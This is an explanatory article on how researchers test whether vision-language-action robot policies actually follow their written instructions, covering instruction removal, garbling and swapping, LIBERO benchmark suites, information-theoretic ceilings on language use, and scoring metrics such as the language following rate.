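# Testing whether robot policies follow their instructions: removing, garbling and swapping the command

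## What the tests ask, and the policies and benchmarks they use

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from large collections of images and text, and train it further on recordings of robots at work, each labelled with an instruction. The design is meant to let someone change the robot's task just by typing a different sentence. To test whether this works, researchers remove, garble or swap the instruction and watch what the robot does.

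Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, swapped the command in a simulated scene of groceries around a basket. The training recordings for that scene show the arm putting the alphabet soup in the basket. The researchers changed only the instruction, asking for the butter, and the arm still put the soup in the basket. In another scene, where the recordings show the butter, they asked for tomato sauce and the arm delivered butter. It also delivered chocolate pudding when asked for salad dressing, and cream cheese when asked for milk. The arm moved competently every time but did the wrong task.

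An instruction can affect a robot's behaviour without selecting the right behaviour, so whether a policy follows instructions is two separate questions. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that four policies were less likely to finish the usual task when an unrelated sentence replaced the instruction, so the wording did affect their behaviour. But when the instruction named a different object in the same scene, the same policies mostly went for the usual one.

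### How a policy learns and how it runs

Training starts from demonstrations. For LIBERO, the simulated benchmark behind most of these tests, human operators steered the arm with a 3D mouse and recorded 50 demonstrations of every task, according to Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*. Each moment of a demonstration supplies one training example: what the cameras and joint sensors registered, the instruction, and the movement the operator made next. Training by imitation (the technical name is behavioural cloning) adjusts the network until its output comes close to the operator's movement. If $\pi$ is the policy, $o_t$ the observation at time $t$, $l$ the instruction and $a_t$ the operator's movement, training minimises

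$$\sum_t \mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o_t, l),\, a_t\big)$$

over all demonstrations, where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch between the two movements.

No term in this sum rewards the network for using $l$. If the images alone are enough to predict what the operator did, the network can minimize the mismatch without the instruction. Inferring the task from the scene instead of the instruction is usually called a vision shortcut.

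A trained policy runs in a closed loop. It receives the current images and the instruction and outputs a short burst of movements. The robot executes them, the cameras deliver new images, and the cycle repeats with the same instruction. On the real arm used in *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), each burst was 15 steps long and took about 80 milliseconds to compute. An episode is one attempt, from a set starting state to success or a time limit. The scene consists of the objects, their layout and the surroundings at the start of the episode.

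The success check is the rule that decides whether the robot completed a given task. In LIBERO it is a list of plain statements about the simulator's state, such as In(soup, basket) or Open(drawer), and the episode counts as a success at the first moment when all of them hold. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, write a policy's performance on a task as

$$J = P\big[\exists\, t \le H : G(s_t, l) = 1\big]$$

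where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $G$ the success check and $H$ the time limit. The check concerns one task only. If it asks about the butter, a robot that neatly delivers the soup gets the same zero as a robot that never moves.

A few policies turn up again and again in this literature:

- OpenVLA-OFT has seven billion parameters and puts out a whole burst of movements in one pass. It derives from OpenVLA, which learned from more than 970,000 robot recordings.
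- π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, has three billion parameters and generates movements by flow matching: it starts from random numbers and refines them, over several steps, into a burst of movements.
- π0.5 is the successor to π0, with a training mixture of robot and non-robot data. Fang and colleagues treat it as the state of the art among the policies they test.
- GR00T N1.7, from NVIDIA, joins a module that interprets images and instruction to a second network that generates the movements by diffusion, which also refines noise step by step.
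- World-action models learn to predict video as well as movements. Jiang and colleagues tested two of them: LingBot-VA, which learns to predict upcoming frames and movements together, and FastWAM, which drops the explicit video prediction once training is over.

### LIBERO and its suites

Liu and colleagues built LIBERO to study lifelong learning, or how well a robot that learns tasks one after another picks up the new ones and keeps the old. They did not aim to test language. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, a guide to a widely used robotics library, lists five suites with 130 tasks in all. One suite has 90 short tasks that the original paper used for pretraining. Papers on VLA policies mostly report results on the other four, which have ten tasks each.

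| Suite | What the robot has to do | What changes from task to task | Does the scene give the task away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Put one of two identical bowls on a plate | Where the wanted bowl stands | Largely |
| Object | Put one grocery item in a basket | Which item | Largely |
| Goal | Various short tasks with one fixed set of objects | Only the goal | No |
| Long (also LIBERO-10) | Tasks of several steps, such as putting both the soup and the tomato sauce in the basket | Objects, layout and goal | Largely |

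A high score on LIBERO's Object or Spatial suite does not necessarily show the ability the suite is named for. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of how instructions travel through such policies, describes Object as a suite about understanding objects and Spatial as a probe of spatial reasoning. The tasks would require those abilities of someone who had only the instruction to go on. But LIBERO typically assigns one task to each layout, as Hou and Zhao (2026) point out in *LangGap*, so the same picture calls for the same movements. A policy could score perfectly on Object by recognising the arrangement of groceries, without connecting the word "soup" to anything.

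Goal is the exception because its ten tasks share one scene, and the picture doesn't show which one the user wants. *LangForce* (2026), which proposes a training method against the vision shortcut, calls these scenes inherently ambiguous. A policy that doesn't use the instruction can average at most one success in ten on Goal. Fang and colleagues found that, with the instruction deleted, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 98.2% of episodes on Object but only 10.0% on Goal. An average over the four suites hides this difference, so anyone reading a LIBERO result about language should look for a separate score for each suite.

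The test tasks are the same as the training tasks. Zhou and colleagues report that the instruction, surroundings, objects and success check stay the same between training and test, and that only the objects' starting positions shift, by amounts too small to notice by eye. They run 50 episodes per task, or 500 per suite. Current policies score above 90% under this protocol, and often above 95%.

Zhou and colleagues tested four versions of OpenVLA, each trained on a different suite, but used a single version each of π0 and π0.5 for all the suites. A version trained on one suite has only ten tasks to distinguish, so a comparison of two policies should state which versions it used.

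Liu and colleagues' own experiments gave early evidence of the problem. They trained a policy on the ten tasks of the Long suite with the real instructions, and again with the instructions replaced by labels such as "Task 5", both encoded by the same language model. On a combined score for learning new tasks and retaining old ones, the labels reached 0.33 and the instructions 0.32, a difference that was not statistically significant. They explained that the encoded sentence merely serves to tell one task from another. This is label lookup, in which the policy uses the instruction as a key to a memorised behaviour and need not connect its words to the objects in view. The policy was a small network, very different from π0.5, so the result is better evidence about the benchmark than about VLA policies.

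### Why success under the correct instruction settles nothing

Suppose two policies are tested on the Object suite. One uses the instruction to find the named item, while the other receives no instruction and has memorised which item goes with each arrangement. Both reach for the same item in every episode, so they earn the same score if they handle objects equally well. Running more episodes would measure that score more precisely but would not distinguish the policies. Jiang and colleagues likewise argue that when the scene and the instruction suggest the same behaviour, success cannot show which one the policy followed.

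Fang and colleagues express this through Bayes' rule. For a movement $a$, an observation $o$ and an instruction $l$,

$$p(a \mid l, o) = \frac{p(a \mid o)\; p(l \mid o, a)}{p(l \mid o)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every movement, so the two factors in the numerator determine which movement is most likely. The first factor is how likely the movement is given the images alone, and the second is how well the instruction fits the movement. When the demonstrations show a single task in a scene, the first factor is already concentrated on the demonstrated movement, and the second has almost no effect on the result. A scene usually allows many more tasks than anyone has demonstrated in it. The two factors favor different movements only when the instruction asks for one of those other tasks, so an observer can tell which factor has more influence only in that case.

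Rewording the instruction also fails to show whether a policy follows it. Fei and colleagues had a language model rewrite LIBERO's instructions, for example replacing "plate" with "flat surface used for holding food". OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 81.5%, a modest drop compared with the fall to 59.7% when they moved the camera. The policy may have understood the rewrites, but Fei and colleagues saw that it could also have picked out a few keywords or hardly used the instruction at all. They thought keywords unlikely because some rewrites replaced the keywords themselves. To decide between the other two explanations, they had to delete the instruction and change the goal.

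### Where the method comes from

The concern that a model may neglect one of its inputs is older than VLA policies. It first arose in visual question answering, where a system answers a written question about a picture. Researchers found models that guessed the answer from the question and made little use of the picture. For example, a model asked what colour a banana is can answer "yellow" without the picture and will often be right. Fang and colleagues place their work in this line of research on models that rely too heavily on one input. The standard check was the single-modality baseline, which withholds one input and measures how much of the score remains.

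Thomason and colleagues applied the check to navigation in 2019. They found that models given only one input beat baselines given both, and recommended single-input runs as standard practice, according to *Which way is 'right'?* (Hahn, Raj and Rehg, 2023). That paper examines navigation models that follow directions like "turn left at the piano" through scanned buildings. One of them, VLN-BERT, scores candidate routes against the directions and picks the best match. In buildings new to it, VLN-BERT succeeded 55.9% of the time with the directions and 30.2% without them.

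So the directions mattered, though less than one would hope. But when Hahn and colleagues swapped "left" and "right" throughout the instructions, VLN-BERT's success rate stayed at 56.1%. The model was matching nouns to landmarks. Another model, which chose its route step by step, dropped from 62.8% to 46.7% after the same swap. The deletion and swap tests therefore measure different things. Deleting the directions showed that VLN-BERT used them, but swapping the two words showed that it did not use them to decide which way to turn.

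Disabling the language input can also test whether a dataset requires language. In *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022) built a system that turned a sentence such as "go to the left of the bottle" into a map of good and bad positions for a motion planner. The system reached the goal 69% of the time with language input and 4% without it, and they took the 4% as evidence that their data required language. LIBERO-Object would fail this check badly. Both studies are old, and their percentages don't apply to present-day VLA policies, which work differently and learn from different data, but the procedure has hardly changed.

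### The four tests

Current tests change the instruction in four ways. The first two still check whether the robot completes the original task, the one that the demonstrations pair with the scene.

- Remove: the tester deletes the instruction and counts how often the robot completes the original task anyway.
- Garble: the tester replaces some or all of the words with random nouns, an unrelated sentence or keyboard noise such as "fdsgfdsgsd", and again scores the original task.
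- Swap: the tester keeps the scene fixed and asks for a different task that it allows, as Fei and colleagues did with the butter, which makes this the test of whether the instruction selects the right behaviour.
- Contradict: the tester asks for something that the scene cannot supply, as when Zhou and colleagues took away the salad dressing, asked for it, and watched the gripper close on the place where the bottle usually stands.

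## Checking whether the scene alone gives away the task

Before changing any instructions, a tester should find out whether a policy needs them to succeed on the benchmark. The tester lists the tasks paired with each scene in the demonstrations, trains a vision-only policy on the same demonstrations, and compares its success with the full policy's on each suite. The vision-only policy receives no instructions in training or testing. Because this check examines the benchmark rather than a particular policy, anyone who later runs a policy on that benchmark can use the result.

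### Listing the tasks and training without instructions

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, listed LIBERO's tasks by reading the files that define them. They confirmed that Goal's ten tasks share one scene and that each Object task has its own. Long has nine scenes for ten tasks because two tasks share a living room, where the instruction decides whether the robot should put the soup and tomato sauce or the cream cheese and butter in the basket. The files also give Spatial a single scene, but its tasks start from different arrangements, so the camera images differ. The list should therefore group tasks by what the cameras show rather than by the files' scene labels.

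Even a careful list can miss a slightly tilted camera, but a network can use the tilt to tell two tasks apart. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Listening Becomes Easier* that the camera or background can easily shift slightly between recordings of different tasks. Training a vision-only policy can expose such cues, since it has nothing else to go on.

For this second step, *LangForce* hides the instruction from an otherwise ordinary VLA policy throughout training. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes the language encoder from a much smaller policy and feeds it a learned constant instead. Everything else should stay the same, so that any difference in performance can be attributed to the missing instruction. Deleting the instruction from an already trained policy takes less compute, but it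 measures how much that particular policy depends on the instruction, not how well a policy could learn to act from images alone.

Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler check. During training, a small classifier learned to identify the task from the policy's encoding of the images, and they tested it on the first frame of each episode. For the policy without language, the classifier's accuracy closely matched the policy's success rate in every LIBERO suite. On Goal, the classifier was right 8.6% of the time, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing, and the policy succeeded in 9.2% of episodes. High accuracy in such a test means that the image identifies the task, but low accuracy is harder to interpret because the classifier may just be too weak.

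### How much an instruction can add

A short calculation gives the most that an instruction can contribute in a given scene. Let $H(l \mid o)$ be the uncertainty about the instruction $l$ that remains once the image $o$ is known, and $H(l \mid o, a)$ the uncertainty that remains once the operator's movement $a$ is known as well. The difference is the information that the instruction and the movement share beyond what the image already provides:

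$$I(l; a \mid o) = H(l \mid o) - H(l \mid o, a) \le H(l \mid o).$$

The inequality holds because the last uncertainty cannot be negative. If the instruction can already be determined from the picture, seeing the movement adds no information about the instruction, and knowing the instruction doesn't help predict the movement.

When $k$ tasks are equally likely in a scene, the uncertainty about the task is $\log_2 k$ bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The instruction can add at most that much information, which is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits for a scene with one task and $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits for a scene with ten. *LangForce* uses this bound to explain why policies come to ignore language. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) had already traced poor instruction following on LIBERO to an extremely small $H(l \mid o)$, the uncertainty about the instruction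 given the observation.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, carry the bound through to training. Suppose that training scores a policy by the log-probability it gives to the operator's movement. The best possible vision-only policy then does worse than the best full policy by

$$H(a \mid o) - H(a \mid o, l) = I(l; a \mid o) \le H(l \mid o).$$

With one task per scene the penalty for ignoring the instruction is exactly zero, however many demonstrations the developers collect.

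Here $H(l \mid o)$ should measure uncertainty about the task, not its wording. Ten ways of asking for the butter would raise it without making the operator's movement any harder to predict, so the bound would be too loose. *LangForce* estimates 8.51 nats per token for Goal, based on how well a trained policy's language model predicts the instruction from the image (a nat is about 1.44 bits, and a token is a word or part of one). But ten equally likely tasks have an entropy of only $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats for the whole instruction. The estimate mostly reflects how badly the model predicts text, so counting the tasks is the better method.

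### The ceiling for a policy that ignores language

The same count limits the success rate. Suppose that $k$ tasks share a scene, and let $q_i$ be the chance that a policy completes task $i$ there. If the policy ignores language, these chances are the same whatever the tester asks for. If an episode completes at most one task, they add up to at most 1. A tester who asks for each task equally often will therefore measure

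$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

If neither the scene nor the command identifies the task, a policy can succeed at most 10% of the time with ten tasks and 50% with two, whether it picks a task at random or always does the same one.

A policy can beat the ceiling if the conditions don't hold. If one of two tasks makes up nine tenths of the test episodes, a policy that always does that task can reach 90%. A policy could also beat the ceiling by doing several tasks in a row, because LIBERO counts an episode as a success if the requested task is completed at any point before time runs out.

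The table below combines the task list and these two calculations with the success rates from *LangForce*. The figures for Long are averages because eight of its tasks each have their own scene, while the other two share one.

| Suite | Tasks per starting picture | Uncertainty about the task | Ceiling without language | Vision-only policy | Full policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 0 bits | 100% | 90.2% | 97.8% |
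| Object | 1 | 0 bits | 100% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 1, or 2 in one living room | 0.2 bits | 90% | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 10 | 3.3 bits | 10% | 9.8% | 97.4% |

### Three pilot experiments

The LIBERO results come from one of three pilot experiments in *LangForce*, all of which used a policy built on a four-billion-parameter vision-language model. A single vision-only policy learned all four suites. It completed 99.6% of episodes on Object, so poor object handling cannot explain its 9.8% completion rate on Goal.

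Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with a policy of 48.9 million parameters, about eighty times smaller. Without language, its success on Goal fell from 95.8% to 9.2%, while its success on the other suites fell by at most 11.2 points. The two networks are so different that the pattern probably comes from the benchmark rather than from a quirk they share. They also tried RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, where removing language raised success slightly, from 75.8% to 78.5% in plain scenes and from 73.4% to 76.1% in randomised ones. The classifier identified the task from the first frame more than 99.9% of the time.

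The pilot on RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, is harder to interpret. A humanoid robot attempts 24 tabletop tasks, such as putting a can in a drawer and closing it. The vision-only policy averaged 44.6% and the full policy 47.8%. With 50 episodes per task, or 1,200 for each policy, chance could plausibly produce that gap. *LangForce* attributes the small gap to test scenes closely resembling training scenes. Yet *GR00T N1* (2025), which describes these 24 tasks, says that most of them include extra objects and containers so that the policy has to pay attention to the language. The policy could still ignore the language if other details of the picture identify the task.

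The average also hides large differences between tasks. The vision-only policy did better at putting a bottle in a cabinet (70% against 46%) and much worse at moving an object from a plate to a bowl (26% against 60%). Both policies also failed more than half the time, so their averages could be close because the full policy, too, guesses when the scene leaves the task open. This may be happening when the task is to move an object from a placemat to a bowl. The vision-only policy managed 32% and the ordinary full policy 44%, but a policy that *LangForce* trained to depend more on the instruction reached 62%. With fifty episodes per task, some of these differences could be due to chance, but a small gap between two low scores is weaker evidence that the scene gives away the task than the 99.6% on Object.

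For the last pilot, the team trained the policies on BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, two large collections of recordings from real robots in varied scenes. The final training loss (the average mismatch with the operators' movements) was 0.13 for the vision-only policy and 0.08 for the full policy. The team then tested both in SimplerEnv, a set of simulated scenes, on four tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. The vision-only policy almost never succeeded, whereas the full policy averaged a 55.2% success rate. *LangForce* takes the similar losses as a sign that visual shortcuts exist even in varied real-world data, and the vision-only policy's poor results in SimplerEnv as the key evidence that these shortcuts fail elsewhere.

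The losses are weak evidence. A loss of 0.13 is about 60% higher than one of 0.08, and nobody knows how much a difference of 0.05 affects success. Losses can also rank policies in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues' LIBERO policy ended training with a higher loss with instructions than without them, although it did far better on Goal with them. *AutoEval* (2025), which presents a system for testing real robots with little human help, found that policies with lower error on held-out recordings tended to do worse on the real robot.

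One possible reason is that most frames of a demonstration show which task is under way. The first frame of a Goal episode is compatible with ten tasks, but once the operator's arm is halfway to the stove, the image shows where it is going. A vision-only policy can therefore predict the actions in most frames well and still fail to predict the direction of the first movement. Because the loss averages over all frames, the few in which the instruction matters most have little effect on it.

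The SimplerEnv result has a different weakness, because the policy lost its instruction and also saw simulated images after training on real ones. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimplerEnv, describes differences in appearance and in the arm's response to commands as the main obstacles to such tests, and reports steps to reduce both. The full policy also switched to simulated images and still succeeded more than half the time, so the switch doesn't make every policy fail. It could still harm some policies more than others. *AutoEval* describes a policy that did very badly at putting an eggplant in a sink in SimplerEnv but often succeeded on the real robot. A vision-only policy may be especially vulnerable if it recognises tasks by the lighting or background, which the simulator replaces.

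It is also impossible to tell from a success rate near zero whether the arm did the wrong task or did nothing useful. To find out whether the simulator removed visual cues to the task, someone would have to run the vision-only policy in real scenes like those in its training data. If it did well there, the real scenes gave the task away and the simulator lacked those cues.

### A policy may use an instruction it does not need

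If a vision-only policy performs well, success did not require language. The full policy may still have learned to use the instruction, because it is a different network that had the instruction available throughout training.

Researchers have tested this same step in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Models that see only the second sentence do surprisingly well, so many people concluded that full models were not reasoning about the pair. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, picked examples that a simple model had got right, in most cases without seeing the first sentence. They then rewrote the part of the input that the simple model had not seen so that the correct answer changed. The full model had learned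 to use that part, even though it could often have answered correctly without it. Over 600 examples, its accuracy was between 75% and 90% for seven of the eight kinds of change, and 42% for the other.

Robot policies vary in whether they use the instruction when the scene alone gives away the task. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, requested a different item in scenes from the Object suite, where a vision-only policy nearly always completes the usual task. OpenVLA-OFT delivered the requested item in 0–1% of episodes, so it effectively ignored the instruction. π0.5 delivered the requested item in 28% of episodes, brought the usual item in 30% and completed neither task in the remaining 42%, so it used the instruction but didn't follow it reliably.

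Xie and Alanwar also made the pictures in Goal give the task away. They painted a small square in the corner of every training image, with a different colour for each of the ten tasks, which brings $H(l \mid o)$ down to zero. An OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on these images still did not learn to ignore language. When the instruction and the square disagreed, it completed the instructed task in 92% of episodes, against 93% for a policy trained without squares. Their explanation is that the pretrained model could already process instructions well enough to fit the data without learning the new cue. The experiment covers only one kind of cue and one short round of training, but a single counterexample is enough to show that the bound does not determine what a policy learns.

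Gerigk and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by varying the network. They trained several policies on the same two Spatial tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. SmolVLA, a small open policy, did not tend to go for the bowl that matched the angle. When they rebuilt it around PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0, it became more prone to the shortcut than any other version they built. The data were identical, so they cannot fully explain the difference.

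A low score from a vision-only policy supports a firmer conclusion, as long as that policy handles objects competently elsewhere. On Goal, the full policy scores 97.4%, far above the 10% ceiling for a vision-only policy, so the instruction must be influencing which task it does. But a policy that used each instruction only as a label to look up a task would get the same score.

### Deciding which suites can support a claim

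A test suite can support a claim that a policy follows instructions if the highest score possible without language is low, a competent vision-only policy scores near that ceiling, and the full policy scores far above it. The claim should cover only choosing among the trained tasks. If the vision-only and full policies both score high, with little gap between them, success on the original tasks doesn't show whether the full policy follows instructions. If both score low, the tester should look at individual tasks or train a classifier to identify the task from the first frame before deciding whether the scene gives the task away.

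Of Goal, Object, Spatial and RoboTwin 2.0, only Goal qualifies by this rule. In Long, only the two tasks that share a living room are informative, and a tester should report them separately. The RoboCasa average doesn't support a claim, and it is still unclear whether the Bridge and Fractal data qualify.

*MESA* (2026) looks like a better candidate. It varies the objects and their positions widely between episodes, and π0.5, when given random instructions from the benchmark, succeeded only when it happened to guess the right task. This test used a trained policy, though, so training a vision-only one would still be worthwhile.

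Suites that fail the check, such as Object, are still good places for a swap test.

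## Scoring which task the robot performed, and how many episodes that takes

Because LIBERO's success check covers only one task, it gives the same zero to failures with different causes. To keep them apart, a tester who asks for the butter in a scene where the demonstrations show the soup should give every episode one of four outcomes:

- Instructed task: the butter is in the basket.
- Original task: the soup is in the basket.
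- Another distractor task: a third item is in the basket.
- No task: the robot completed nothing that the scene allows.

The fourth outcome is hard to interpret unless the third is recorded separately. In 42% of episodes, π0.5 delivered neither the item that Xie and Alanwar requested nor the usual one. The arm may have fumbled the right item in some of these episodes and delivered a third item in others.

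### Checking for every task at once

A simulator can evaluate many success checks during the same episode. *MESA* stores a list of wrong goals with each scene. In one published example, the instruction is to open a box, put the apple in it and close it. The table also holds a bell pepper, a tray, a bottle of water, a pan, a tomato and a squash. The file lists 17 wrong goals, such as the tomato in the box or the apple on the tray. (One of the 17 is the pan on top of itself, which no robot will manage.)

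Anyone who generates such a list by program should read through some of it. In this scene the instructed task requires the apple to be in the box and the box to be closed, but each wrong goal requires only one placement. A robot that puts the apple in the box and leaves the box open is scored as completing no task, but if it does the same with the tomato, it is scored as completing a distractor task. The counts then make the policy look worse at following instructions than it is. Requiring a closed box in both cases would fix this.

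*MESA* made sure that the instructed task was not already complete when an episode began and that the cameras could see the target object. A tester should check the wrong goals in the same way, or the robot will get credit for putting a bowl on a plate when the bowl started there.

### When to end the episode

The counts also depend on when the episode stops. Suppose again that the tester asks for the butter, and that the simulator checks for every item.

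| What the arm would do, given time | Stop once the butter arrives | Stop at the first completed task | Run to the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the butter, then the soup | Instructed | Instructed | Both |
| Deliver the soup, then the butter | Both | Original | Both |
| Deliver only the soup | Original | Original | Original |

*MESA* looks for distractor tasks only in episodes where the policy failed the instructed task, so it would count the middle row as a success. That rule gives credit to a policy that recovers from a mistake, but also to one that puts every item on the table into the basket, one at a time.

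Stopping at the first completed task is the better default for a swap test, because it puts each episode in exactly one class and shows which task the policy completed first. A tester with enough computing time can instead run every episode to the limit, log when each task was completed, and work out all three counts from the log. What the arm does after finishing the instructed task deserves little weight, though, because demonstrations usually end there and don't show the policy what to do next.

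### Touching, reaching and lifting

To complete a task, a policy has to choose the right object and handle it well. Earlier events in the episode are better evidence of the choice than completion is.

Fang and colleagues report a grounding rate, the share of episodes in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, whether or not the robot completes the task. They also count how often it touches the original task's object. In one of their suites, π0 touched the named object in 70.9% of episodes and the original task's object in 37.1%. These add up to 108%, so it must have touched both in at least 8% of episodes. A touch may also be a collision on the way to something else. The measure cannot distinguish between tasks that use the same object, such as putting a bowl on the stove and putting it on the cabinet.

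Recording only the first object touched removes the overlap but still counts collisions. Recording the first object grasped is safer, although it misses attempts in which the policy goes to the right object but cannot pick it up. To include these, a tester can record a committed approach, in which the gripper stays within a set distance of one object for a set time. Both thresholds are arbitrary, so the tester should fix them before looking at any results. In a crowded scene, the gripper may be within the set distance of two objects at once.

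Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InstructMove*, a benchmark of scenes with several plausible targets, combine two stages in one score. For an instruction to pick something up, it is

$$S_{\text{pick}} = 0.5\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{reach}] + 0.5\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{lift}],$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the event happened with the right object and 0 otherwise. When the robot must also put the object somewhere, the score gives a quarter each for reaching the object, lifting it, reaching the destination and placing the object there:

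$$S_{\text{place}} = 0.25\,\big(\mathbb{1}[\text{reach object}] + \mathbb{1}[\text{lift}] + \mathbb{1}[\text{reach destination}] + \mathbb{1}[\text{place}]\big).$$

Zhao and colleagues treat reaching a distractor as a failure to follow the instruction, and reaching the right object without lifting it as a failure of control. The average score doesn't distinguish between these failures. A policy that always reaches the right object but never lifts it averages 0.5, and so does a policy that lifts the right object half the time and reaches for the wrong one otherwise. Only the second has trouble with instructions, so results for reaching and lifting should be reported separately, as they are in *InstructMove*. There, GR00T N1.7 reached the right object fairly often but rarely lifted it, and a success rate alone would not have shown how often it reached the right object.

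Faithful and biased success are stricter because they count only completed tasks: the instructed task for faithful success and the original task for biased success. Both are easy to compare with ordinary benchmark scores. But a policy can score low on faithful success either because it ignores the instruction or because it is clumsy. Biased success helps to distinguish these cases, since a policy that often completes the original task can handle objects. Neither measure shows when the robot delivers a third item.

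### The language following rate

*MESA* tries to remove the effect of clumsiness by leaving out the episodes in which the robot completed nothing. If $S$ is the share of episodes that complete the instructed task and $D$ the share that complete a distractor task instead, the language following rate is

$$L = \frac{S}{S+D}.$$

In a swap test, $D$ should include the original task as well as all the others. *MESA*'s scenes have no original task, because each contains a new set of objects in new positions. The program that builds them starts with the objects that the instruction needs, then adds others that were paired with them in training. If the task is to put an apple in a basket, it might add a second item that went into baskets in the demonstrations, or a plate that apples went onto. Every scene therefore contains several pairings of object and destination that the policy has learned.

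The team trained seven policies on these tasks, using 7,000 demonstrations of 70 tasks for a one-armed robot and 6,833 demonstrations of 57 tasks for a two-armed one. One was a diffusion policy trained from scratch. PG-Bin and PG-FM started from PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0, without any earlier robot training. PG-Bin outputs movements as discrete steps, while PG-FM generates them by flow matching. The other four were GR00T N1.6, π0, π0.5 and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movements as a compressed sequence of tokens. Each policy attempted every test task 50 times.

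| Policy | One arm: success | One arm: L | Two arms: success | Two arms: L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 1.1% | 14.4% | 10.6% | 27.2% |
| PG-Bin | – | – | 18.3% | 60.0% |
| PG-FM | 22.8% | 64.3% | 30.4% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 20.0% | 56.9% | 35.6% | 73.1% |
| π0 | 31.7% | 63.6% | 29.6% | 51.5% |
| π0-FAST | 35.3% | 65.1% | 39.4% | 67.3% |
| π0.5 | 52.0% | 74.9% | 48.7% | 73.0% |

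These are averages over five suites. They exclude PG-Bin's one-armed results because of a software bug. Success and language following don't always go together. With two arms, π0 and PG-FM succeeded about equally often, but when PG-FM completed a task, it was considerably more likely than π0 to have completed the right one.

Results on the different suites show where a policy fails. One suite repeats the trained tasks among new objects. The others use positions left out of training, new examples of familiar objects, new combinations of trained steps, and kinds of object absent from the training tasks. *MESA* reports $S$ and $L$, and rearranging the formula gives $D = S(1-L)/L$. For π0.5 on the trained tasks, $D = 0.628 \times 0.124 / 0.876 \approx 0.09$, which leaves about 28% of episodes with no completed task. The last two columns of the table below come from the same calculation.

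| Suite (π0.5, one arm) | Instructed task, S | L | Distractor task, D | No task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tasks | 62.8% | 87.6% | 9% | 28% |
| New positions | 68.6% | 84.5% | 13% | 19% |
| New examples of objects | 55.4% | 76.9% | 17% | 28% |
| New combinations | 46.7% | 81.5% | 11% | 43% |
| New kinds of object | 26.4% | 44.1% | 33% | 40% |

Success fell on the last two suites. With new combinations, nearly all the lost successes became episodes in which the robot completed no task. With new kinds of object, π0.5 completed a wrong task more often than the right one.

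The same happened on the two-armed robot, where π0.5 completed the right task with new kinds of object in 18.6% of episodes and a wrong one in about 46%. GR00T N1.6 completed the right task in 26.1% and a wrong one in about 21%. *MESA* suggests that GR00T did better because its training left the vision-language model unchanged, which may have preserved what that model had learned about object names. The two policies also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

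It also matters which wrong object the arm picks up. π0.5's mistakes were mostly between lookalikes, such as an apple in place of a tomato or a peach, whereas the diffusion policy's were scattered. Confusing similar objects suggests that the instruction is influencing the policy's choice.

### What the language following rate leaves out

When the robot completes no task, the outcome doesn't show which task it attempted. The arm may have reached for the right object and dropped it, done the same with the wrong object, or done nothing recognisable. If it had one target per episode, the share of episodes in which it attempted the instructed task lies between $S$ and $1-D$. For π0.5, that range is 63% to 91% on the trained tasks and 26% to 67% with new kinds of object. Only a record of which objects the arm approached or grasped can narrow these ranges.

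The rate $L$ resolves the ambiguity by assumption. Let $g$ be the share of episodes in which the policy goes for the instructed task, $c$ its chance of completing that task once it tries, and $c'$ its chance of completing a distractor task once it tries one. Then

$$L = \frac{g\,c}{g\,c + (1-g)\,c'},$$

which equals $g$ only if $c = c'$. With new kinds of object this may be false, because the instructed object is unfamiliar and many of the distractors are not. If the familiar ones were twice as easy to handle, an $L$ of 44% would mean that π0.5 went for the right object about 61% of the time.

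A further *MESA* experiment makes that explanation less likely. The team had GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose AI model not trained on these demonstrations, control the two-armed robot by issuing target positions. With new kinds of object, it succeeded in 52.4% of episodes, compared with 41.2% on the trained tasks, and its $L$ was 79.5%. The objects were evidently not especially hard to handle for a system that recognised them. But GPT-6.1-Sol controlled the arms differently from the trained policies and much more slowly, so the objects could still have been harder for those policies.

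The number of possible tasks matters, as it does for plain success rates, because a policy that chose at random among $k$ equally easy tasks would have an $L$ of $1/k$. Anyone who reports $L$ should also report $S$ and $D$ separately and the number of tasks each scene allows.

### Scoring physical robots

With a physical robot, someone has to put the objects back by hand before each episode and, without a simulator state to consult, judge afterwards what the arm did. Lighting changes, objects end up slightly out of place, and the judge may hope that one policy wins.

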